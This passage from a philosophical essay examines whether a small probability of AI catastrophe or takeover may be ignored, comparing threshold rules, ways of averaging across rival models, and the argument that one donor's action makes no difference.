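The scale still matters when someone assesses the two parts separately. Suppose the growth model has an abnormality of 2, a takeover adds 2, and the threshold is 3. The sum through the growth model is 4, so the person may ignore the takeover if the sum through the plateau model is higher. Squaring all the figures makes the parts 4 and 4 and the threshold 9, so the sum is 8 and the person can no longer ignore the takeover. A person can avoid this by judging directly how abnormal "growth and a takeover" would be, since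 the disjunction rule needs only the order of such combinations, but that judgment is harder to make.

More seriously, credence plays no part in deciding what to ignore. Suppose AI will exceed human ability only if at least one of 20 lines of research produces a breakthrough. Each has a 3% probability of success, independently of the others, and each success would be a surprise with an abnormality of 3. The probability of growth is

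1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46.

This has the structure of Smith's 20 roof supports. By the disjunction rule, growth is as abnormal as the least abnormal breakthrough, so its abnormality is 3. A takeover through growth therefore has an abnormality of at least 3, and a takeover through a plateau has an abnormality of 4, both above the threshold of 2. So the person may ignore the takeover when their credence in growth is 0.46, almost the same as the 0.45 at which averaging first allowed it. They can't avoid this conclusion by saying that 20 attempts can be expected to produce some breakthrough, because under Smith's axioms "at least one breakthrough" is normal only if a breakthrough in some particular line would be normal.

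## Applying a probability threshold across rival models

Someone who divides their credence between the growth model and the plateau model can apply a threshold in several ways. They can test the probability of catastrophe averaged across the models. They can test the chance of catastrophe within each model, then average the chances that meet the threshold. Or they can test their total credence in the models where a catastrophe is possible.

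These tests can give different results. Suppose a person has credence 0.001 in the growth model, where the chance of catastrophe is 0.01, and puts the rest of their credence in a plateau model, where catastrophe is impossible. The averaged probability is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, which is below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, so they may ignore the catastrophe. But the chance of catastrophe within the growth model is a hundred times the threshold, and their credence in that model is ten times the threshold. If they test either of those numbers instead, they have to count the catastrophe.

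### The floor under an averaged probability

An averaged probability is a sum with no negative terms, so it can't be smaller than any one of them:

averaged probability of O ≥ [credence in M] × [chance of O in M], for every model M.

If we have credence 0.1 in a growth model that gives catastrophe a probability of 0.01, the average probability across models is at least 0.001, however low the probability is under a plateau model.

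The person may ignore the catastrophe only if their credence in the growth model is below the threshold divided by the chance of catastrophe under that model. At a threshold of one in a million and a chance of 0.01, the credence must be below 1 in 10,000, so the person must be more than 99.99% confident that the growth model is false.

| Threshold | Credence in growth must be below, if its chance is 0.01 | The same, if its chance is 0.1 |
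|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | About 1 in 1,450 | About 1 in 14,500 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Monton, about 1 in 2 quadrillion | About 1 in 20 trillion | About 1 in 200 trillion |

A credence in growth below the limit isn't enough by itself, because the plateau model also adds to the average. If the chance of catastrophe under that model were 0.001, as in the earlier figures, the average would be 0.001 even for someone with no credence in growth.

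The person may also be unsure what chance the growth model should give. Rethink Priorities handles this uncertainty the same way, by dividing the model's credence among versions with different exact chances. If half of the 0.1 credence goes to a version with a chance of 0.01 and half to a version with a chance of zero, the floor drops only to 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Doubt about the growth model's numbers therefore lowers the floor much less than one might expect, as long as a dangerous version keeps a reasonable share of the credence.

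### When the reassuring argument may be flawed

An expert who has studied a danger may report a probability of one in a billion, which looks low enough for most thresholds. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the probability of disaster *if the expert's argument is sound*. With X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the argument is sound, the probability a person needs is

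P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

The overall probability of a catastrophe is a weighted average of its probability if the argument about it is sound and its probability if the argument is flawed. For example, a solid-looking report might put the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader might think there is a 1 in 1,000 probability that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 probability of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the reported figure. The same correction applies to a report that calls a catastrophe impossible, because the probability is zero only if the report's argument is sound.

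A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be an optimistic guess. Ord and his co-authors cite a study of biomedical papers that found a raw retraction rate of about 6 in 100,000. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Even that rate would leave out the many flawed papers that are never retracted. However, physicists may make fewer errors than medical researchers.

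The main evidence comes from particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York started up, some people worried that it could produce a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would make the probability of a flaw about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk. The safety case did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies have survived natural collisions, and people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however high the risk. Two researchers noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so in this case the flaw had not concealed a danger.

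For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable loss. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, then

P(X given not-A) × P(not-A) ≤ 1,000 ÷ 6,500,000,000 ≈ 0.00000015.

Even if only 1 in 10,000 such arguments has a serious flaw, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a value that low without an argument, and concluded that the safety report should not settle the question. They also stressed that the numbers were illustrative.

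When an argument gives a probability of one in a billion, doubt about the argument almost always raises that figure, because almost any estimate a person would make assuming the argument fails is higher. For middling probabilities, doubt could just as well lower the estimate. One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to end the world and the risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% probability that they are wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the one in a billion rises to about one in ten million.

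Independent arguments can reduce the doubt about whether a risk estimate is sound, though they can't eliminate it. Ord and his co-authors praise a study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for giving three such arguments. Several physical theories imply that the black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge, as a dangerous one would have to. If they could lose it, they must grow too slowly to matter, because otherwise dense stars would not have lasted as long as astronomers observe.

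The formula applies equally to an argument that AI will level off. If the argument fails, AI might still level off for some other reason, so its failure shouldn't count as proof of the growth model. Suppose a person is 99% confident in the argument, thinks growth is 50% likely if it fails, and gives catastrophe a chance of 0.01 under growth. The floor is then

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00005,

or 1 in 20,000. To get below one in a million, the person would need to be more than 99.98% confident in the argument. A second, independent argument for a plateau would help them more than restating the first one with greater conviction.

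### The mean and the median

A mean can be high because of a model that a person thinks is probably false. Some people consider this a distortion and prefer the median or another average that gives less influence to extreme values. Bates (2022) made this case in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest about AI forecasts. Bates's figures are too old to use as a current estimate of the risk, but they show how much the choice of average matters.

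Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence, they estimated the probability of each of six steps leading to a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AI. The steps came from a model Joseph Carlsmith published in 2021. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts, each time picking a random respondent's answer for every step and multiplying the six answers together.

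The artificial forecasts were mostly much lower than 18.7%, because one low answer makes the whole product low, however high the other answers are. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that unchanged. The median forecast was just under 3%. The headline figure of 1.6% was the geometric mean of the odds, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back to a probability.

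However, about 5% of the forecasts put the risk at 50% or more. These forecasts alone contribute at least 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%, to the ordinary mean of all the forecasts, so that mean must be above the headline figure. The actual mean was about 9.6%.

For a threshold on the averaged probability, the ordinary mean is the right choice. The online post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who put the probability of an event at 1% and 10%, and a listener who has no idea which of them to trust. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%, which the post calls a bad answer. Suppose the listener faced 1,000 separate cases, with each expert right in half of them. About 5 events would happen in the 500 cases where the first expert is right and 50 in the 500 where the second is right. The total of 55 is 5.5% of the cases, which matches the ordinary mean of the two estimates.

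Forecasters often pool many people's predictions with a geometric mean, and this method has done well on large sets of questions whose answers later became known. But those people often have overlapping evidence about the same question. Even a supporter of the method recommends the ordinary mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, such as the growth and plateau models.

A geometric mean is also zero whenever one model's probability of catastrophe is zero, however little credence that model is given. Bates ran into this problem in the survey and changed answers of 0% to 1% (and 100% to 99%) so that the odds could be calculated.

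The median has a different fault, which is that it can disregard any model with less than half of the credence. Take a person with credence 0.6 in a plateau model where the chance of catastrophe is one in ten million, and 0.4 in a growth model where it is 0.05. The three averages are:

| Average | Result | Below Buffon's threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | About 1 in 50 | No |
| Geometric mean of the odds | About 1 in 50,000 | Yes |
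| Median | 1 in 10 million | Yes |

Readers of the essay also questioned how it combined the answers. Choosing each step's answer from a different person assumes that someone pessimistic about one step is no more likely to be pessimistic about the next. If a survey had two respondents, one answering 0.1 for all six steps and the other 0.9, their own overall estimates would be one in a million and 0.53, with a mean of about 0.27. Mixing their answers at random would lower the mean to 0.5⁶, or about 0.016. The effect was smaller in the real survey, where keeping each person's answers together gave a mean of about 17% instead of 9.6%. Other readers objected that a catastrophe might not need all six steps, in which case multiplying their probabilities would understate the risk.

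Bates writes that a low risk is not necessarily negligible, and that a 1.6% risk of dying would be a reason to think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger. All the averages in the essay are far above Buffon's threshold. The essay's more lasting point is that a single average hides what a person could learn. If most of the risk comes from one model, finding out whether that model is true may be very valuable, because the right precautions in a dangerous world differ from those in a safe one.

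### Testing the chance inside each model

The person could instead apply the threshold to each model separately, treating any probability below it as zero, and then average the results. This method keeps in the calculation every catastrophe that would be kept by applying the threshold to the averaged probability. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so if the averaged probability reaches the threshold, the probability in at least one model must reach it too.

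The reverse isn't true. The person with credence 0.001 in growth ignores the catastrophe if they average first, but if they screen first, they give it a weight of 0.00001. If they value the catastrophe at −1,000,000, it adds nothing to the expected loss in the first calculation and 10 in the second, which could easily decide whether a precaution is worth taking.

Screening first can still reduce the weight of a catastrophe it keeps. Here the threshold is 1 in 10,000 again:

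| | Credence | Chance of catastrophe | Contribution to the average | Contribution after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth model | 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |
| Plateau model | 0.9 | 0.00009 | 0.000081 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.000111 | 0.00003 |

The averaged probability is just above the threshold, so the catastrophe counts in full. After screening, it counts at about a quarter of that weight. Applying the threshold again, to the total, would then exclude the catastrophe altogether, so the guarantee holds only for someone who screens once.

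The same sensitivity to order arises in a different problem. Kosonen (2021), in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, argues that ignoring small probabilities for each individual can give a different result from ignoring them for the whole population. A prospect can then look better for every person without being better overall. Averaging across models before applying the threshold also exposes a person to a money pump like Kosonen's risky ticket. They may ignore a catastrophe today, then learn that the growth model is true, which raises the catastrophe's probability from 0.00001 to 0.01.

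Screening first avoids that jump, but it has two serious drawbacks. One is that, like the nearest-distance rule, it can't dismiss the mugger, because he keeps his promise in some model that has a little credence. The test removes outcomes that have a small chance within a model, such as a very long run of tails in the St Petersburg game, but it doesn't remove models that have small credence.

Whether an outcome passes the test also depends on how finely a person divides the models. On a fair roulette wheel, the chance of four 12s in a row is about one in two million, so someone with a threshold of one in a million ignores it. But they could replace "the wheel is fair" with a huge number of models that each specify exactly how the croupier will spin the wheel and release the ball. Four 12s are certain in a few of these models, so the result now passes the test, although the person's beliefs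 about roulette haven't changed. The probability averaged across models is the same under both descriptions. Similarly, for AI, someone could split a growth model with a tiny chance of takeover into one version in which the safeguards hold and another in which they fail, and the takeover would pass the test in the second.

### Outlandish Possibilities are Negligible

The credence test comes from Kaczmarek, who turned to it after finding that averaged distances could let him ignore an even chance of destroying the world. His revised rule, Outlandish Possibilities are Negligible, lets a person ignore outlandish outcomes when making a fully rational decision. An outcome is outlandish if it happens only in models that the person scarcely believes and "which together receive a tiny portion" of their credence. Kaczmarek adds that the person might have given those models no credence if practical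 rationality hadn't seemed to require some.

To apply the rule, the person adds up their credence in every model where the outcome can happen:

support for O = sum of credence in M, over all models M where the chance of O is above zero.

If the support is tiny, they may ignore O. Otherwise they weight it by its averaged probability as usual. Snow in Los Angeles is unlikely but has nearly complete support, because it fits the models most people believe, so the warlord's offer counts. The mugger's spell works only in models with almost no credence, so they may ignore it. The garage device destroys the world if string theory is true, which gives the danger a support of 0.5, so Kaczmarek can no longer ignore it.

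Since a chance can't be above 1, the averaged probability of an outcome is never higher than its support. If a person uses the same cutoff for both, the averaged test lets them ignore every outcome that Kaczmarek's rule lets them ignore, so Kaczmarek's rule is the more cautious one. It is less cautious only if someone sets a higher cutoff for credences than for probabilities. With a cutoff of 0.01 for support, they could ignore a catastrophe with an averaged probability as high as 0.009.

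The rule works only if models exclude some events completely. If ordinary physics gave even a minute chance to an event that looked exactly like the spell, a high-credence model would allow that event, so it would no longer be outlandish. Andrew Warren raised this point with Kaczmarek, who accepts that a small credence in magic is negligible "at the level of models but not at the level of events". He treats models as hypotheses about how the world is arranged that allow no exceptions.

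That is a demanding condition for a model of AI, since few technology forecasters would describe their views as exceptionless. On a strict reading of the plateau model, no AI system ever exceeds human ability broadly, so a takeover by such systems gets all its support from the growth model. But a forecaster who expects a plateau may mean only that further progress is very unlikely. If their model gives such a takeover a one in a billion chance, the takeover's support is close to 1, and they have to count it at that tiny weight however little credence they give to growth.

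### Splitting a model into variants

The word "together" in Kaczmarek's definition prevents people from dismissing a model by dividing it into improbable variants. Suppose a person has credence 0.1 in the growth model and divides it into 100,000 equally credible variants, according to the AI's design, the company that builds it and the year. Each variant then has a credence of one in a million. If the definition left out "together", the person could dismiss every variant separately, and so dismiss the whole growth model despite giving it a 1 in 10 chance of being true. Because the word is there, they must add up the variants' credences. An AI takeover is possible in every variant, so its support is 0.1.

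This keeps a person from ignoring the risk of a takeover only if they treat takeover as one outcome. "A takeover by this design, from this company, in this year" can happen in just one variant, so its support is one in a million. A person could still call each specific takeover outlandish and ignore all 100,000 of them. Under naive discounting, a long enough list of outcomes makes every item ignorable, and the same problem returns here when someone divides both the outcomes and the models.

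One repair is to limit the total credence of everything a person ignores. Pruss considers a limit of this kind for small probabilities and objects that it doesn't settle which possibilities to drop. In his game with a random whole-number prize, a person could start by dropping the lowest prizes or some others. Likewise, if the limit is 0.01, the person can drop a tenth of the growth variants, and their answer will depend on whether they drop those that end in a takeover or those in which AI cures diseases. But the limit does stop them from dropping all the takeovers when these have a total credence above 0.01.

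Barrington argues that people who ignore states below a probability cutoff also become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between larger and smaller losses in the states they ignore. A company that dismisses AI takeover as outlandish would have no reason to choose a design with a one in a billion takeover risk over an equally profitable design with a one in two million risk.

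### Two outlandish bets

Kaczmarek raises a related worry about his own rule, which permits people to ignore outlandish outcomes but doesn't require it. If someone is offered two outlandish bets that are equally unlikely to pay, and the first pays twice as much as the second, the rule lets them ignore the first prize, count the second, and choose the second bet. That choice is irrational because the first bet dominates the second.

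The same could happen with two equally expensive safeguards against a takeover, if one would prevent every takeover and the other only half of them. A person could ignore takeovers when judging the better safeguard and count them when judging the worse one.

Kaczmarek notes that the problem disappears if the rule *requires* people to ignore outlandish outcomes, since they would then refuse both bets. This works when the bets cost something. If they are free, or the person has to take one, both are worth nothing under the stronger rule and there is no reason to prefer the larger prize. The stronger rule would also make it irrational to pay for protection against an outlandish danger, which Kaczmarek is reluctant to say. He leans towards letting people take chances on outlandish outcomes. Smith's simpler solution is to ignore the same outcomes for every option. The person then either counts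 takeovers for both safeguards and prefers the better one, or ignores them for both and needs a tiebreaker.

### Rounding down what the evidence cannot measure

Kaczmarek doesn't say how small a "tiny portion" is. A Rethink Priorities essay offers a way to choose the cutoff, based on how precisely a person can measure a credence from their evidence. It contrasts two reasons for rounding a small probability down to zero. A person might know the chance exactly and still think it better to ignore it, which is Monton's position on the St Petersburg game. Or the person might be unable to tell what the probability is, and so have no basis for acting on one tiny value instead of another. According to the essay, the second reason survives the usual objections much better.

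The essay compares evidence to a ruler marked only in centimetres. The ruler can show that a board is between 10 and 11 cm wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6 cm. Similarly, a weather forecaster may be able to distinguish a 10% probability of rain from a 30% one, but not 11% from 12%. The essay's question is how finely anyone's evidence can measure the probability of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. If the evidence can't distinguish a probability from zero, a person may treat the two as the same, just as they might treat 0.50001 as 0.5.

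Pascal's mugging shows why this matters. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the mugger will pay $1 billion for the victim's wallet. If the victim keeps the wallet, a second mugger might offer $2 billion for it. The victim should keep it for now if the probability of that is above one in two billion, but nobody can confidently compare probabilities this small. Monton, whose argument the essay develops, thinks people should prefer life-changing decisions that they wouldn't reverse after a minute adjustment to their probabilities.

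This bases the cutoff on something outside the decision itself, unlike Buffon's and Monton's figures. It also explains why the cutoff might vary, since evidence about lotteries is far more precise than evidence about muggers. The essay concedes that some arbitrariness remains, because a person still has to decide how much imprecision is too much.

The main difficulty is that vague evidence doesn't show that a probability is low. A coarse ruler can't distinguish a 10.4 cm board from a 10.6 cm one, but that is no reason to call either 10 cm. If someone's evidence is compatible with any probability of catastrophe from 0 to 0.05, it supports rounding up to 0.05 as much as rounding down to zero. Rounding down would also let people with worse evidence ignore larger risks, because their ranges would be wider. The online post *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* compares a risk that a person puts at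 5%, though it could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%, with another estimated at 0.1% from strong data. Attending only to the well-measured risk would mean neglecting one that is probably much larger.

Rethink Priorities describes a new technology whose probability of killing everyone on Earth is somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million, and asks why a person should act on zero instead of a positive figure in that range. Its answer draws on the philosopher Sarah Moss, who holds that someone with a range of reasonable credences may choose which one to act on, partly for practical reasons. When underestimating a danger would be far worse than overestimating it, those reasons favour a higher figure. Rounding down is more acceptable when every option carries a tiny probability of disaster and nobody can tell which is largest. Rethink Priorities also notes a loophole in this view. If people always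 have some model on which the probability is zero, then zero is always in the range and they may always round down.

The evidence test also has trouble when the growth model is split into variants. A person may have good reasons for a credence of about 0.1 in growth but no idea how to divide it among 100,000 variants that differ in design, company and year. Each variant's share is tiny and impossible to measure, so the test gives a sensible answer only if the person applies it to the total.

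### Three credences in the growth model

We can compare the tests using a takeover that is impossible under the plateau model and has a probability of 0.01 under the growth model.

| | Credence 0.1 | Credence 0.001 | Credence 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probability | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Averaged test, Buffon's threshold | Count | Ignore | Ignore |
| Averaged test, 1 in a million | Count | Count | Ignore |
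| Chance inside each model, either threshold | Count | Count | Count |
| Outlandish Possibilities are Negligible | Count | Depends on what is "tiny" | May ignore |
| Epistemic rounding down | Count, unless the evidence can't separate 0.1 from zero | Depends on the evidence and the cost of errors | Often may ignore, but not if underestimating is much worse |

At a credence of 0.1, the takeover is hard to dismiss. No ordinary use of "tiny" covers 1 in 10, and the averaged probability is well above both thresholds in the table. Only someone whose evidence about AI is so poor that their 0.1 is little more than a guess could still dismiss it, and the objection about vague evidence is strongest in their case.

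The tests give different results when the credence in growth is 0.001. A person with this credence is 99.9% confident that AI will never broadly exceed human ability, and may feel that the opposite view deserves no more attention than magic. They would still have to count the takeover at a threshold of one in a million. They can ignore it at Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 only because the chance of takeover under growth is as low as 0.01. If that chance were 0.1 or more, the averaged probability would reach Buffon's threshold and the takeover would count there too.

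The case for ignoring the takeover is strongest at a credence of one in a million, but even an averaged probability of 1 in 100 million is about 20 million times Monton's threshold. A credence that low is hard to justify. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* reports that Yudkowsky doubts whether a person can be 99.99% confident that 53 is prime, yet he would put the probability that a random stranger controls a simulated universe below one in a quintillion. Ord and colleagues observe that running a lottery requires predicting probabilities below one in a million. Organisers can do this because they know how the draw works. To justify a credence of one in a million in growth, a person would need either an equally well-understood mechanism that stops AI from advancing or a reason to treat growth like the stranger's claim.

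Even then, the person could ignore only the takeover. A terrorist attack that uses AI to cause mass death is possible in the plateau model, so its support is almost 1 and Kaczmarek's rule never permits them to ignore it. With a threshold of one in a million, the averaged test would permit them to ignore the attack if the plateau model gave it a chance of one in a billion, but not if the chance were 0.001, the figure used earlier.

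## Whether the threshold applies to the catastrophe or to one action's effect on it

All the tests so far apply the threshold to the probability that an outcome happens. A person deciding whether to donate, take a job or support a policy could instead apply it to the probability that their choice changes whether the catastrophe happens. That probability may fall below the threshold even if an AI catastrophe is too probable to ignore, which would give them an excuse to do nothing about it.

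The two numbers can be very far apart. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 100, and a donation would remove one ten-millionth of that risk. The probability that the donation prevents a catastrophe is

0.01 × 0.0000001 = 0.000000001,

or 1 in a billion. The catastrophe is a hundred times more probable than Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, while the donation's effect is a hundred thousand times below it.

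Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that a high probability of catastrophe does not answer the worry that one person's action is very unlikely to prevent it. Thornley imagines a stranger who says that God's coin will decide whether everyone goes to hell, and who offers to prevent this in exchange for a wallet. The probability of hell is 50%, but handing over the wallet would almost certainly change nothing. Thornley is more hopeful about AI, because the outcome is still so open that one person's chance of averting a catastrophe may be high enough to matter.

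An action can't reduce a catastrophe's probability by more than that probability, so if the probability is below the threshold, any reduction is too. The converse doesn't hold, because an action may reduce an above-threshold probability by less than the threshold.

### The no-difference argument

In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) rejects the argument that people may ignore a catastrophe they are almost sure not to affect. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she calls this argument the strongest of the three arguments from small probabilities that she considers.

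Her example is a donor with $10,000. The Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, would save about 2.5 lives with the money. Spent on AI safety, it would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years by 1 in 10 billion. There are three possible situations:

| | Catastrophe whatever the donor does | The donation decides | No catastrophe whatever the donor does |
|---|---|---|---|
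| Probability | About 0.001 | 0.0000000001 | About 0.999 |
| Give to AI safety | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Do nothing | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |

A donor who ignores the middle column sees no benefit in giving to AI safety and so chooses the bednets. For a donor who maximizes expected value, the AI donation is better if a catastrophe would take more than 2.5 ÷ 0.0000000001 = 25 billion lives. That is about three times the number of people now alive, so reaching it requires counting future people. Kosonen calculates that there would be enough of them if humanity's expected lifespan is at least 265 years, which she finds plausible.

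Even among people who accept a threshold, the argument works only for some. A donor who uses Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold may ignore the middle column. Monton's threshold is about 200,000 times lower than 1 in 10 billion, so a donor who uses it has to count that column.

The argument is also a form of state discounting, the rule that ignores improbable states of the world, and it has the same faults. Someone could ignore even a 10% chance of averting a catastrophe by dividing the catastrophe into enough versions that differ in severity. The argument can also produce circular preferences, and Kosonen constructs an example with a malaria charity and two AI safety programmes.

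### A billion ways to stop an asteroid

Kosonen's more general reply is about what happens when many people reason like the donor. Rethink Priorities describes such a case from the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell. In it, an asteroid is about to end all life on Earth. A billion separate actions would each cut the risk of extinction by 1 in a billion, but each requires a moderate sacrifice. If everyone ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 million, each person sees their own action as a sacrifice with no benefit, and nobody acts.

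In Kosonen's version the actions are attempts to hit the asteroid. If a billion missiles each have an independent 1 in a billion chance of hitting, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

The threshold rule gives up a better than even chance of saving the world to avoid a moderate cost to each person.

Applying the threshold to the catastrophe itself doesn't always help. Kosonen also describes many asteroids, each with a tiny probability of hitting Earth, and defence systems that can each target only one. The threshold lets each operator ignore their own asteroid, even though one of the asteroids will probably hit. Thousands of AI developers could be in the same position, each responsible for one system with a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe.

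Kosonen concludes that the no-difference argument fails either way. If people should consider what they can achieve together, a small individual contribution doesn't justify dismissing AI risk. If they shouldn't, following the threshold rule means the asteroid hits, which is a strong reason to reject the rule. The blog post *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* makes a similar point about AI, that low individual odds can't be a reason for nobody to work on an important problem.

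A defender could reply that a theory of individual choice doesn't have to produce good results for groups, since selfish people can also do badly as a group when each does what is best for themselves. But the people in the asteroid case are not selfish. They may all want the same thing and follow the same theory, and they still end up with a result that the theory ranks as worse.

### What $1 billion might achieve

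To apply this reply to AI, we need some idea of what people could achieve together. Kosonen estimates that $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. She bases this on two figures that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill gave in 2021. They put the risk over the next hundred years at 0.1% or more, and they thought $1 billion would remove at least 1% of it:

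0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

The $10,000 donation is a hundred-thousandth of this sum, and its estimated effect is smaller in the same proportion.

Kosonen calls the estimate conservative. She mentions a median expert estimate of 5% for an AI catastrophe at any time, which would raise the effect of the $1 billion to 1 in 2,000. The other input, the 1% reduction, is a judgment about what the money could achieve and is harder to check.

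On the conservative figures, the joint effect is above Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 but below Buffon's. To exceed Buffon's, a group would have to spend $10 billion, and this assumes that the last billion does as much good as the first.

Grouping donations also increases the cost. At 2.5 lives per $10,000, $1 billion spent on bednets would save 250,000 people. Cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would save an average of 80,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. As with the single donor, AI safety saves more lives on average only if more than 25 billion lives are at stake. Grouping the donations means that a person can't ignore their effect, but it doesn't make AI safety the better use of the money.

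### Seat belts and lifetime policies

People can also group their own actions over time. Greaves and MacAskill point out that driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a seat belt. They argue that acting on similar odds of improving the far future isn't fanatical either.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* raises two objections. One is that wearing a seat belt requires almost no sacrifice, whereas fanaticism is about large sacrifices. The other is that the 500 miles are an arbitrary unit. The risk over one mile is about 1 in 500 million, so a driver with Chappell's threshold of 1 in 100 million could decide at the start of every mile that the belt isn't worth fastening. They would then drive all 500 miles without a belt, even though they think a journey of that length calls for one.

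The post's solution is to judge seat-belt wearing as a lifetime policy. It puts the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100. That doesn't quite fit the figure of one in a million per 500 miles, at which a 1 in 100 risk would take 5 million miles of driving. But even half a million miles would bring the risk to about 1 in 1,000, ten times Buffon's threshold.

A comment on Thornley's post defends AI safety in a similar way, arguing that the many actions available to a person add up to a significant change. An ordinary donor's actions may not add up to enough, though. On Kosonen's figures, giving $10,000 every year for 40 years would lower the risk by 40 in 10 billion, or 1 in 250 million, which is still far below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. Kosonen allows that very large donors and people who work directly on these risks may have a non-negligible effect.

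Most people's donations therefore count only if we include what others do, and a reader of the seat-belt post objects to including it. If a driver talks themselves out of wearing a belt today, they will probably use the same reasoning tomorrow, so today's choice affects later ones. But the driver has much less influence over humanity's strategy for avoiding catastrophe.

### Lewis's cutoff of one in a million

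Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Most*, small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, approaches the question through risks that people already take seriously. He suggests that no probability of one in a million or more should raise the worry about Pascal's mugging. His examples include:

- **Flying.** A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still train for it and make a plan before each take-off.
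- **Voting.** In an election with more than 10 million voters, the probability that one vote decides the result may be below one in a million. Many people think it is worth voting for the sake of everyone the result affects.
- **Asteroids.** The probability that one large enough to destroy civilisation hits Earth is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century. Astronomers look for them anyway, and most people are glad that they do.

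Lewis accepts that some of these precautions may be excessive. Airlines might spend too much on safety, for example. But he thinks we should show this by comparing the costs with the benefits, not by ruling out the risk in advance as too small.

These examples mainly show what people do and approve of, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's objection to Buffon, that everyday reactions to risk may not be rational, applies to Lewis too. The examples are better evidence that people don't follow a threshold as high as Buffon's, even when they think they are being sensible.

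The single $10,000 donation still falls below the cutoff. Its effect on the risk is 1 in 10 billion, a level that Lewis says can reasonably be called Pascalian. But he notes that small risks can add up. He estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of injury, so a person who did this every day for 60 years would have roughly a 1 in 6 chance of being hurt. Lewis therefore suggests a looser test, under which a risk should count if it reaches one in a million "on at least one reasonable way to slice it". The donation passes this test if it is reasonable to treat it as part of the $1 billion.

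One reader replied that even a much smaller probability can count if good evidence supports it. As an election grows, each vote is less likely to be decisive but the result affects more people, so the reason to vote stays about the same. Another reader thought AI safety differed from Lewis's examples because there are no records of past cases to learn from. The chance that a year of someone's research prevents a catastrophe might be the product of five guesses, each uncertain by a factor of ten. Lewis would lower the estimate to reflect such doubts, by several factors of ten if necessary, then use the result like any other probability. Epistemic rounding down would instead let the person treat the chance as zero.

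### Choosing the group

Without some limit on which actions can reasonably be grouped together, a person could choose a grouping to suit their conclusion. They could dismiss AI risk by judging each donation alone, or justify funding AI safety by adding up donations until their combined effect on the probability of catastrophe passes the threshold.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* seems to use both methods. It treats a $10 gift as part of a $1 trillion effort to reduce existential risk. But it considers a hypothetical weak researcher alone, and dismisses their work because it lowers the risk by only 1 in 10²⁰. The two verdicts are consistent if we group each action with as many similar ones as people might realistically take. A hundred million gifts of $10 make up Kosonen's $1 billion and together lower the risk by 1 in 100,000. A million such researchers would together lower it by only 1 in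 100 trillion.

Kosonen reviews several theories of why other people's actions should matter, and each implies its own limit. One holds that groups have reasons to act and their members have reasons to do their part. Another, from the philosopher Julia Nefsky, says that an action can help bring about an outcome without being decisive, but only if it is uncertain whether the outcome will happen and whether enough people will act, and the outcome depends partly on how many do. AI safety appears to meet these conditions. However, Nefsky has doubted that the collective problems she discusses include cases like the asteroid, where each person has a small chance of success whatever the others do.

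Evidential decision theory sets a clearer limit on the group. Under this theory, people treat their own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose, so a donor should include others to the extent that the donor's decision is evidence about theirs. If that decision reveals little about anyone else's, the group is small and the no-difference argument could still apply.

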